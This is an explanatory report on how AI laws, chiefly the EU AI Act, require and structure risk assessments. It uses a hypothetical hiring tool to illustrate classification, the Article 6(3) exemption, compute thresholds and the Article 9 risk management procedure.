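# Risk assessments for AI systems: how regulation requires them, how they are designed and audited, and whether they should limit what is delegated to AI

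## Risk-based regulation and the vocabulary of risk

A risk assessment of an AI system examines what harm the system could cause, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether the risk that remains after precautions is acceptable. Several AI laws now require such assessments, with stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. Software that helps decide who gets a job faces heavy requirements, while a spam filter faces light ones or none. Regulators of food, banks and factories have used this approach for decades.

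Suppose a supermarket chain receives 4,000 applications for 200 trainee manager posts and buys software to read and rank them. Recruiters will read the top 600 and reject the rest unread. Someone should first check how well the software ranks applicants and which of them it treats badly, but it is not obvious who. The software company knows how it built the tool and on what data, but it has never seen these applicants. The supermarket knows the posts and the applicants but cannot see inside the tool. A public authority starts out knowing neither the tool nor the applicants, and it has many other tools to consider.

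In law, the software company is the provider, meaning it develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The supermarket is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The EU's AI Act, the most extensive of these laws, covers providers that sell into the Union wherever they are established (scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Californian company selling to a supermarket in Lyon therefore falls under it.

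### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm is damage to someone's health, safety, property or rights. Here, the harm is that a well-qualified applicant loses the chance of an interview. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and the obvious one here is the training data. If the provider trained the tool on past hires, few of whom had ever taken a career break, the tool may have learned to give lower scores to applicants with a break. A hazard can exist in a system for years without causing harm. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

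Suppose the provider tests the tool on applications that experienced recruiters have already judged. The tool puts 6 in 100 qualified applicants with a career break below the cut-off, compared with 2 in 100 of those without one. After the provider retrains the tool, the first figure falls to 3 in 100. That rate, together with the harm a lost interview does to a person, is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. The provider cannot determine by further testing whether 3 in 100 is low enough. It needs risk acceptability criteria, which are rules for deciding whether it may accept a residual risk. The provider sets these rules in advance because it would be tempted to choose ones the tool passes if it had already seen the results.

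The vocabulary of risk differs between fields. In their influential paper *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation*, Black and Baldwin (2010) observe that food and environmental regulators talk of hazards and risks, while financial regulators talk of impact and probability. AI law borrows from several of these traditions, which is one reason its documents can be hard to compare.

### Assessment, management, audit

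Five procedures with similar names apply to the hiring tool. Risk assessment means identifying risks, estimating them and judging them against the acceptability criteria. The career-break test would be one part of it. Risk management is the continuing process that includes risk assessment, along with reducing risks and monitoring the system in use. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 9 of the AI Act as requiring the provider of a high-risk system to maintain a documented risk management system throughout the system's life. If a new customer used the hiring tool to recruit lorry drivers, whose applications differ greatly from those of trainee managers, the provider would have to notice this and run the tests again.

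An impact assessment starts with a particular use of the system and the people it affects, and the deployer is often best placed to carry it out. The supermarket would ask what happens to the 3,400 applicants whose applications nobody reads, whether they will learn that software ranked them, and how they could object. The answers depend heavily on how the tool is used. If recruiters read all 4,000 applications and used the ranking only to decide the order, the same tool with the same error rate would do far less harm. European employers may already have to carry out this kind of assessment, since EU data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data, which, according to Irigoyen and colleagues, includes AI-driven profiling and automated decisions.

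A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before sale, that a product meets its legal requirements. Often no outside inspector is involved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states in its recitals that, among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, outside assessment bodies are currently relevant only for biometric systems. Hiring is on that list but is not biometric, so the provider of an ordinary tool for ranking job applicants assesses its own conformity.

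An audit is a structured check of an assessment, an organisation or a system against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. One auditor of the hiring tool might rerun the career-break test on new applications. Another might check only that the provider has a written testing procedure and followed it. Both could call their work an audit and still disagree about the tool, because a company can faithfully follow a poor procedure.

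### Regulating by risk

"Risk-based" is a loose term, and the Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019) suggests that this is partly why it is popular. The article also points out that any regulator charged with preventing accidents or pollution is in one sense already risk-based. Black and Baldwin are more specific. Regulators can't enforce every rule in every firm at all times, so they have always had to choose where to look. Under a risk-based framework, they make that choice explicit and give reasons for it.

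They find five core elements in such frameworks:

1. The regulator settles its objectives, that is, what it is protecting.
2. It decides its risk appetite: which risks it will tolerate, and at what level.
3. It assesses the possible adverse events and their likelihood, looking both at the dangers inherent in a business and at how well the managers control them.
4. It scores or ranks firms or activities. Some regulators use three grades; the UK's Financial Services Authority had fifteen.
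5. It ties inspectors and, often, enforcement effort to the scores, although in practice the effort does not always follow.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) illustrates these elements with the simple example of European meat inspection. The objective is public health. Inspectors measure the risk by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*, and they examine an animal or carcass further if it shows a warning sign.

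In the AI Act, legislators did much of this work themselves, sorting uses of AI into groups beforehand and attaching duties to each, instead of leaving an agency to grade firms one by one. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels: unacceptable risk, which covers nine banned practices; high risk, which includes software for sorting CVs; limited risk; and minimal or no risk. The law aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

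Risk appetite depends less on measurement than the other four elements do. Black and Baldwin say that how much risk a regulator tolerates often depends in the end on politics, and the Act's short history supports them. The 2026 amendment added a ninth ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The recital behind the ban cites the spread of "nudification" apps and the gravity of the harm to victims, but not a measured rate of harm that had passed a threshold.

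Risk-based regulation differs from two older methods. One is to fix a technical specification in law, such as a ban on ranking tools using an applicant's postcode. Julia Black, interviewed in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, compares such uniform rules to speed limits that stay the same whatever the road conditions. They are clear and cheap to enforce, but they always prohibit some harmless conduct and miss some dangerous conduct. A postcode rule, for example, would not help the applicant with the career break. Fixed rules also become outdated. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and that regulation should start by requiring developers to disclose what they do about safety.

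The other method is liability after harm. A rejected applicant can sue and receive compensation if a court finds unlawful discrimination. Companies with harmless tools then have no paperwork to do, and precautions are left to the companies that know most about the tools. But this method relies on injured people finding out that they have been injured. The European Commission gives this difficulty as a reason for the Act. It says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a given result, so it can be hard to tell whether a hiring decision treated someone unfairly. An applicant who never hears of the ranking won't know to sue over it. Compensation after a catastrophe would also come too late to be much use.

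In practice, laws mix these methods. The AI Act's bans are fixed rules. Colorado's new statute imposes notice duties and also sets out how courts divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits.

The most serious objection to regulating by risk concerns the probability half of the definition. Fry, drawing on Black's work, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate either the probability or the size of the harm, and that calling this "risk" makes the assessment seem more precise than it is. The strength of this objection depends on the system. A hiring tool makes thousands of similar decisions, so a provider can count its errors, but there is no series of past catastrophes from which to estimate the chance that a frontier model, one of the most capable general models, will cause one. Fry also argues that deciding what counts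 as a risk means deciding whose interests matter, and this objection does apply to the hiring tool. An assessor who counts only the supermarket's bad hires won't record what happened to the good applicants it turned away.

Black and Baldwin wrote just after the financial crisis of 2007–9, when many people believed that risk-based supervision in Britain had failed to protect the public from the collapse of the banks. They did not reject the method, but concluded that scoring risks is a starting point for examining a problem, to be used alongside other tools, and that it is too simple to see it as a mechanical, quantitative procedure.

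### Why the firm does most of the work

In the hiring case, the provider has the training data and test results, and employs the engineers who remember why they built the tool as they did. An authority assessing the tool from scratch would first have to obtain all of this, then do the same for every other tool on the market. Environmental regulators faced this problem long ago. Black and Baldwin report that firms in England and Ireland often carry out the quantitative assessments themselves, while Portugal's regulator could pay a third party to do them.

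Banking supervisors have tried to make firms check their own risk management. Under the Australian model that Fry describes, business managers identify and reduce risks, separate specialists review and challenge their work, and a third function gives the board independent assurance every year that the firm is following its risk framework. This suits a bank, but a ten-person start-up selling a hiring tool has nobody to spare for the second and third jobs.

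Under self-assessment, the authority knows mainly what the provider wrote down, and the provider wants to sell the product. If the provider never tested for career breaks, its file contains no worrying figure, and an official who reads it will find nothing wrong. Scores add to the problem because, as Black and Baldwin warn, a number that looks certain may hide the doubts of whoever assigned it.

Legislators have responded by giving regulators powers to check more than a company's documentation. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, can order companies to give access to their systems and explain them. It can also enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside experts, and a company that supplies misleading information can be fined. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office exclusively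 supervises only some systems, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority would normally supervise a specialist company's hiring tool built on another firm's model. Inspection powers are more useful when officials already suspect a problem than when they are deciding which company's file to examine.

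### The main regimes and their dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The dates below come from the amending regulation and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions |
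| 2 December 2026 | The added ban on sexual imagery |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I |

The duties for hiring tools were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A provider that follows one of these harmonised standards is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that they had published one standard by October 2026, on quality management.

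A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 may keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch early, and perhaps to put off a redesign that would improve the tool. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

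Three US states have passed laws on frontier models. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) summarizes both as generally requiring developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks. Illinois also requires yearly audits by independent third parties, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

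Canada has one of the oldest rules, which applies to the government itself. Since 2019, federal projects that automate decisions about people have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels carry heavier duties. Irigoyen and colleagues still list the rule as binding in 2026.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required yearly impact assessments of high-risk systems, but the state replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the assessments. From 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers documentation of a tool's uses and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool, and a person who receives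 an adverse decision may ask for human review.

California's separate rules on automated decisions start the same day and also cover hiring. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only where a tool substantially replaces human judgement. They do not apply if a reviewer understands the tool's output, weighs it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The supermarket's recruiters might meet that test for the 600 applications they read, but could hardly meet it for the 3,400 they do not read.

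## Which systems must be assessed

When EU legislators wrote the AI Act, they made most of the judgement about which AI systems are dangerous enough to need testing. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) calls this an abstract risk assessment because it deals with types of use, such as recruitment, rather than particular products. A concrete assessment looks at one system in the setting where people will use it. If the abstract assessment places a system in a low-risk category, the law may never require a concrete one.

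Legislators have used several criteria to decide which systems must be assessed: the system's purpose, its safety role in a product, the computing power used to train it, the developer's revenue, and the importance of the decision it affects.

### Listed uses

Annex III of the AI Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the specific uses listed make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. They give the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police, so its system falls outside the law enforcement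 uses.

A system's class depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant and bans its use for recruitment in the terms of service, but its website shows a manager using it to shortlist candidates. Under the European Commission's draft, the assistant would still be high-risk. A customer who uses an ordinary system for a listed purpose takes on the provider's duties.

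At this stage, human involvement does not affect whether a system is on the list. The supermarket's ranking tool would be on it even if recruiters read all 4,000 applications. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses that are at least as risky as those already on it. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Safety roles in products

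Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is either a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product, and if the product requires an outside conformity assessment.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the July 2026 amendment, narrowed both conditions. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that stops lift doors closing on a passenger has a safety function, but software that chooses where an empty lift should wait, to shorten queues, does not. The queue software still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A product no longer meets the second condition if it needs outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to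 health or safety, such as radio interference.

The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's main regime. The Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of a factory robot will therefore assess the robot's AI under that law instead.

### Computing power, revenue and consequential decisions

General-purpose models have no single intended use, so they cannot be listed by use. For these models, the AI Act applies a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If a model exceeds 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, reduce such risks and report serious incidents. The US state laws on frontier models set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

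The Paypers reports that New York's law also has a revenue threshold, and that its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold spares start-ups, and officials can check it in a company's accounts. But revenue is a better sign of whether a company can afford to comply than of whether it is dangerous, since a company with almost no revenue can train a powerful model with its investors' money.

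Other American laws define which systems they cover by the decisions those systems are used to make. Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced, covered systems that were a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", one that significantly affects a person's access to something like a job, a home or a loan. California's rules exempt tools whose output a human reviewer properly checks, but such a review would not affect whether a system falls under Annex III.

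California's test is closer to the actual risk, because a ranking that recruiters often overrule does less harm than one they always follow. But to apply the test, an authority would have to find out how recruiters use the ranking in practice. Examining the product would not show this, and the provider may not know either.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider whose system is on the Annex III list may still conclude that it is not high-risk, on the ground that it does not materially influence decisions. The law's text, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

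1. The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a completed report.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review. A tool that spots inconsistencies in a teacher's grading is one example.
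4. It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or economic situation. The European Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. The tool might meet the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and stays high-risk.

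Under the Commission's interpretation, a provider whose system meets one of the conditions does not have to show separately that the risk is low. The provider has to identify what task the system performs, but does not have to estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. The exemption could therefore cover a tool that misfiles one application in twenty but not a ranking tool with no measurable bias.

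Before selling the system, the provider must record the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. Authorities can ask to see this record at any time. They can also reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has any of the duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to assess risk.

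The provider must also enter the exempt system in an EU database. The Commission proposed changes to this duty in November 2025, but Parliament and Council agreed the following May that providers must register, according to Digital Policy Alert. An earlier version of the form, in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the countries where the system was on sale. The final 2026 amendment deleted both. A supermarket that looks up a sorting tool can now see which condition the provider relied on, but not why. The change saves the provider very little work, since it must still write out its reasons for its own file, and it removes the part of the entry that was most useful to people outside government.

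### Three cases

**A tool that sorts files.** The supermarket buys software that puts each application into a folder for the post applied for, flags duplicates and returns incomplete forms. Recruitment is a listed use, but these are narrow procedural tasks, like the Commission's example of software that files visa documents into fixed folders. The provider can claim the exemption as long as the tool never hides a document or labels one as more useful than another. The tool would lose the exemption if it were part of a larger system whose combined output influenced who got an interview. The guidelines treat such a system as a whole, so a provider can't gain the exemption by splitting a ranking tool into modules that look harmless.

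A tool that ranks job applicants cannot qualify for an exemption. The Commission says that giving a score or rank goes beyond a narrow procedural task. Ranking is not a preparatory task either, because the tool evaluates each applicant instead of supplying general information. Even if the provider found a way around both points, a tool that predicts how well someone will do a job is profiling that person, which rules out an exemption.

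**A tool that drafts a benefits decision.** A city council buys software to help officials decide on claims for housing support. Evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits is a listed use, and what happens next depends on when the tool does its work:

- If it only finds the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance for the official, it may be doing a preparatory task. The guidelines use almost this example.
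- If it reads the claim and drafts a refusal for the official to sign, it recommends an outcome in a specific case. The official's signature does not make the draft preparatory, so the system is high-risk.
- If the official decides first and the tool then turns the decision into a clear letter, it may be improving a finished human activity, provided the letter leaves the claimant's rights and money exactly as the official decided.

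The second and third versions could run on the same model and produce identical letters, but the risk differs because in the second a tired official with forty claims to clear may sign whatever the software proposes. The task-based test reflects this difference fairly well.

### Whether the categories follow the risk

*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) argues that the EU AI Act regulates by risk only in part. Ebers, a law professor who favours regulating by risk, had support for the paper from the technology industry association CCIA Europe. Annex III of the Act defines high risk for typical cases, and nobody checks whether a given system fits the type. The duty to manage risk applies only to systems already classified as high-risk under the Act, so providers mostly reduce risks that lawmakers have identified.

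He says this causes errors in both directions. Tools that detect duplicates or improve wording may fall under the list, and their providers must then show that the tools qualify for an exemption. A robot that talks to elderly people in care, or an app that gives exercise and nutrition advice, could affect someone's health but may face few duties under the Act if it does not qualify as a medical device.

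Ebers also criticises how the legislators drew up the list. The Commission admitted in its impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, and Parliament and Council later added further areas with little explanation. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". He adds that, unlike EU medical device law, the Act never weighs a system's benefits against its risks.

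The systems left off the Act's list are a more serious problem than the harmless tools on it. The provider of a duplicate finder has to write a short record and fill in a database entry, which is a minor burden. But nothing in the Act makes the provider of an unlisted care robot assess its dangers. Other laws on product safety and data protection may help, but otherwise people in care have to wait for the Commission to notice the problem and amend the list.

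Gasiola and colleagues find more logic in the categories than Ebers does. They argue that the Act takes a "severity-first" approach. It first selects uses where the harm would be grave, and probability matters only afterwards, as when Article 6(3) exempts systems unlikely to cause that harm. They contrast this with expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm with severity 1,000,000 and a one-in-ten chance of a harm with severity 10 both score 1 on that measure, but the Act does not treat them alike.

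They also find that legislators weighed benefits when writing the Act. For instance, it bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons. This answers part of Ebers's last objection, although a provider with an unusually beneficial tool can't ask the legislators to weigh the benefits again.

Their own concern is "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever way of measuring risk gives the answer it wants. The provider of the retrained hiring tool could report a 3 per cent chance of harm for each qualified applicant with a career break. If 100 such people apply and the errors are independent, it could just as correctly report a chance of about 95 per cent (1 − 0.97^100) that the tool wrongly rejects at least one of them. A provider might also collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend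 requiring estimates under several interpretations.

If courts accept the Commission's reading of Article 6(3), calculations like these won't win a provider an exemption, because the exemption depends on the system's tasks, not on probabilities. A provider might then be tempted to describe its product in a way that avoids the requirements. Officials can compare that description with the sales materials, but only if they know the product exists. A provider has to register an exempt system only if it accepts that the system is on the Annex III list, so one that calls its ranking tool a "candidate communication platform" and says it falls outside the list won't register it.

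The main reply to the critics is that companies need to know their duties before they start selling. A listed use is high-risk in every member state, whereas national authorities judging each system separately could reach different answers about the same tool. A case-by-case trigger would also be somewhat circular and expensive, since someone would have to assess every system to find out which ones need assessing. Gasiola and colleagues point out that measuring probability may mean analysing billions of records, which small companies can hardly afford, and they also weigh the cost to regulators. A list also helps outsiders, since a rejected job applicant can see that recruitment is on it without access to anyone's test data.

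Canada's questionnaire for government projects, which sets each project's level through fixed questions, is a possible middle way. It might work less well for thousands of private sellers with a reason to score low. On balance, the replies make a good case for using a list to decide who must carry out an assessment, but a weak one for what is on the present list. The Commission could strengthen the case for the list's contents by publishing evidence of harm whenever it adds or removes a use.

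### Computing power as a proxy for danger

The case for counting operations is based on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more computing power make fewer prediction errors. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that these improvements tend to bring greater capabilities, and that a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. Developers also know early how much computing power they will use, because they have to plan and pay for it. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore treats a threshold as a first trigger that selects a subset of models for closer attention.

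The link between training and capability has since weakened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the computing power spent on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Capability now depends more than it did on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from feedback on its attempts, and on the computing power a model uses while answering.

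Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares two OpenAI models from 2024 to show the effect. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, while o1, which had extra training in reasoning and more time per answer, scored 77 per cent. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. These gains took little additional computing power. Reinforcement learning counts towards the EU's cumulative total, but it can add far more ability per operation than further pre-training.

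Developers can also build on existing models by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, or by fine-tuning a finished model for a new purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the computing power of pre-training. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would therefore stay below 8.1 × 10^24 after fine-tuning, which is under the EU line, regardless of what abilities it gained. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute-based regime imposes duties based on the computing power a model uses when it runs.

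The threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many of those will be ordinary by then, and checking them all would leave regulators less time for the most capable few. Ebers doubts that the threshold was based on danger. He cites an account of the negotiations according to which France and Germany successfully lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it.

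Computing power is still a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, and *Beyond Training* defends it as a pre-screen. It is a poor reason to believe that a model below the threshold is safe. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. But the Commission needs evidence of what such a model can do before designating it, and the Act does not require the provider to test for systemic risks until after the designation.

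## How a provider assesses risk, step by step

Once an AI system is classified as high-risk, its provider must assess the risks of that particular system. Article 9 of the AI Act sets out this duty in ten short paragraphs, and Europe's standards bodies have drafted a procedure for carrying it out.

Suppose a provider sells a hiring tool to many employers. Each year the tool screens 10,000 qualified applicants, 2,000 of them over 50. It wrongly rejects 9 per cent of the over-50s (180 people) and 5.25 per cent of the others (420 people). The provider knows none of these numbers when it starts its assessment. A good assessment should find them and then determine whether the provider may sell the tool.

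### What Article 9 requires

The law's text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, obliges the provider to run and document a risk management system for the product's whole life. The provider must:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in intended use;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse;
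3. evaluate any other risks that appear in data from monitoring after release;
4. adopt measures against the risks.

The duty to adopt measures, read literally, covers only the risks of intended use. But a later paragraph on choosing measures refers to every risk the provider has identified and evaluated, so a provider that identifies a likely misuse would be unwise to ignore it.

Other articles of the Act require good training data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. A product can meet all of these and still be dangerous, and Article 9 requires the provider to look for any remaining danger. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

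After taking measures, the provider must judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable. The article gives no figure for either. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino, in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), call an earlier version of this paragraph a "normative statement" about how much risk European society will bear.

One paragraph of Article 9 limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider therefore doesn't have to answer for things it cannot influence, such as an employer's decision to advertise a job on only one website. Read literally, the paragraph would also exclude a grave risk that no redesign or warning could reduce, even though that risk might be the best reason not to sell the product.

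### A procedure borrowed from medical devices

*AI Risk Management* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is a draft standard numbered prEN 18228. It is based on ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices. Its scope section follows the wording of ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) almost line for line, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also follows the medical standard's order, from risk analysis through evaluation and control to the review of remaining risk.

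The medical device model suits a hiring tool fairly well. A hiring tool's provider sells it to an employer, which uses it on applicants, much as a device maker sells to a hospital, which uses the device on patients. In both cases the person at risk did not choose the product and never deals with its maker.

The AI draft differs from ISO 14971 in some ways. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association, notes that providers must now assess discrimination and privacy intrusions as well as physical injury. The draft has a long section on acceptability criteria and a chapter on testing, but no heading for benefit-risk analysis. In ISO 14971, that is the step where a manufacturer may argue that a device's medical benefits outweigh a residual risk that fails the criteria. The provider of an AI hiring system would find that argument hard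 to make anyway, because the employer gets most of the benefit while the applicant bears the risk.

The draft may still change without notice, according to its cover. It went out for comment on 7 May 2026 and is due to be published on 30 March 2027, according to iTeh's catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*. DIN, the German standards institute, took comments on a bilingual version until 11 November 2026. If the standard is published in March, providers of hiring tools would have eight months before their duties begin.

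That date could slip. The companion standard on quality management failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry that gathered those votes and comments closed in January 2026, and the Commission announced the finished standard's listing in the EU's Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed it there. Schuett warned in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that writing the standards might take several years.

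Outsiders have had little chance to follow the work because, according to ETUC, confidentiality rules cover every ongoing project. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudsman had asked the Commission to change this. Meanwhile, providers can use existing international standards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) bases its method for checking compliance with Article 9 on several of them, including ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, and expects to use prEN 18228 once it is final.

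### Purpose, misuse and criteria

The analysis begins with a statement of the intended purpose, which every later estimate depends on. For the hiring tool, this might be "to rank applications for junior management posts, for review by a recruiter".

The provider then lists foreseeable misuse. The draft defines this as use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Such misuse need not be deliberate. A recruiter with 300 files to clear may treat the ranking as final. An employer may use the tool to choose staff for redundancy. Applicants may use another AI system to write applications tailored to the ranking.

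The provider also needs to set its criteria for acceptable risk before it sees any results. The draft requires these criteria to be objective but lets the provider choose the levels. The definitions in iTeh's sample of the draft recommend consulting the people affected, or "proxies" such as advocacy groups and independent experts who can speak for them. An association of older workers would be an obvious choice here.

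Suppose the provider adopts two criteria:

- **Total:** after all controls, the tool wrongly rejects no more than 4 per cent of qualified applicants.
- **Equality:** no age group's rate of wrong rejection is more than 1.25 times another's.

### From hazard to harm

The draft places two links between a hazard and the harm it may cause. A risk scenario plays much the same part as what medical-device engineers call a sequence of events: it describes how the hazard comes to matter. A hazardous situation is the point at which people are exposed to the hazard. The hiring tool might have these chains, among others:

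| Hazard | Risk scenario | Hazardous situation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data with few hires over 50 | The model learns to give long careers low scores | A qualified applicant of 57 falls below the cut-off | She loses an interview because of her age |
| A document reader built for recent certificates | It fails to recognise a qualification from 1985 | The tool treats a qualified person as unqualified | He loses an interview because of a reading error |
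| Scores that look more exact than they are | Recruiters stop opening low-scoring files | Nobody reads an application the tool has misjudged | A correctable error becomes a final rejection |

Writing out the chain of events from hazard to harm lets the provider see where it could intervene. Better training data would remove a hazard, and a recruiter who rereads the applicant's file would prevent harm after the hazardous situation has arisen.

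Each of these chains can occur without a malfunction. A hiring tool that reproduces an employer's past preferences, for example, is working as its engineers built it. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) contrasts this with older engineering practice, using cars as an example. The standard ISO 26262 treats a vehicle hazard as the result of a part behaving wrongly, and the industry later added another standard as cars came to rely on AI.

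The draft's definition of harm covers damage to health and interference with fundamental rights, even if the interference causes no detriment. This could change how many harms a provider counts. Suppose the tool marks down an applicant because of her age and a recruiter then reinstates her application. A provider that counts only lost interviews would leave her out, but the tool has arguably still interfered with her right to equal treatment.

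Catalogues of known risks can help a provider list hazards, though no list will be complete. Irigoyen and colleagues describe the AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks by subject, such as discrimination or misinformation, and by cause: whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it occurred.

### Estimating and evaluating

For each chain, the provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The draft notes that probability includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding the harm. Medical-device practice often splits the calculation accordingly:

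probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the chance that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the chance that it then leads to harm. For a qualified applicant over 50, P1 is 0.09. If nobody rereads the rejected applications, every error leads to a lost interview, so P2 is 1 and the probability of harm is also 0.09.

A provider can rate severity in bands, such as minor, serious and grave, instead of assigning a number. A lost interview may be minor for someone with a job and serious for someone who has been out of work for a year. The draft allows for this by including temporary circumstances, such as job loss, among the things that can make a group vulnerable.

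Evaluation means comparing the estimates with the criteria. Before any controls, the tool wrongly rejects 600 of 10,000 qualified applicants, or 6 per cent, which fails the criterion on totals. The rate is 9 per cent for over-50s and 5.25 per cent for the others, or about 1.7 times as high for over-50s, which fails the criterion on equality. The provider therefore has to reduce the risk.

### Testing

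The provider can only know the error rates it has used so far from tests. Article 9 requires testing before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. The draft's chapter on testing covers planning, monitoring, reporting and tests in real-world conditions.

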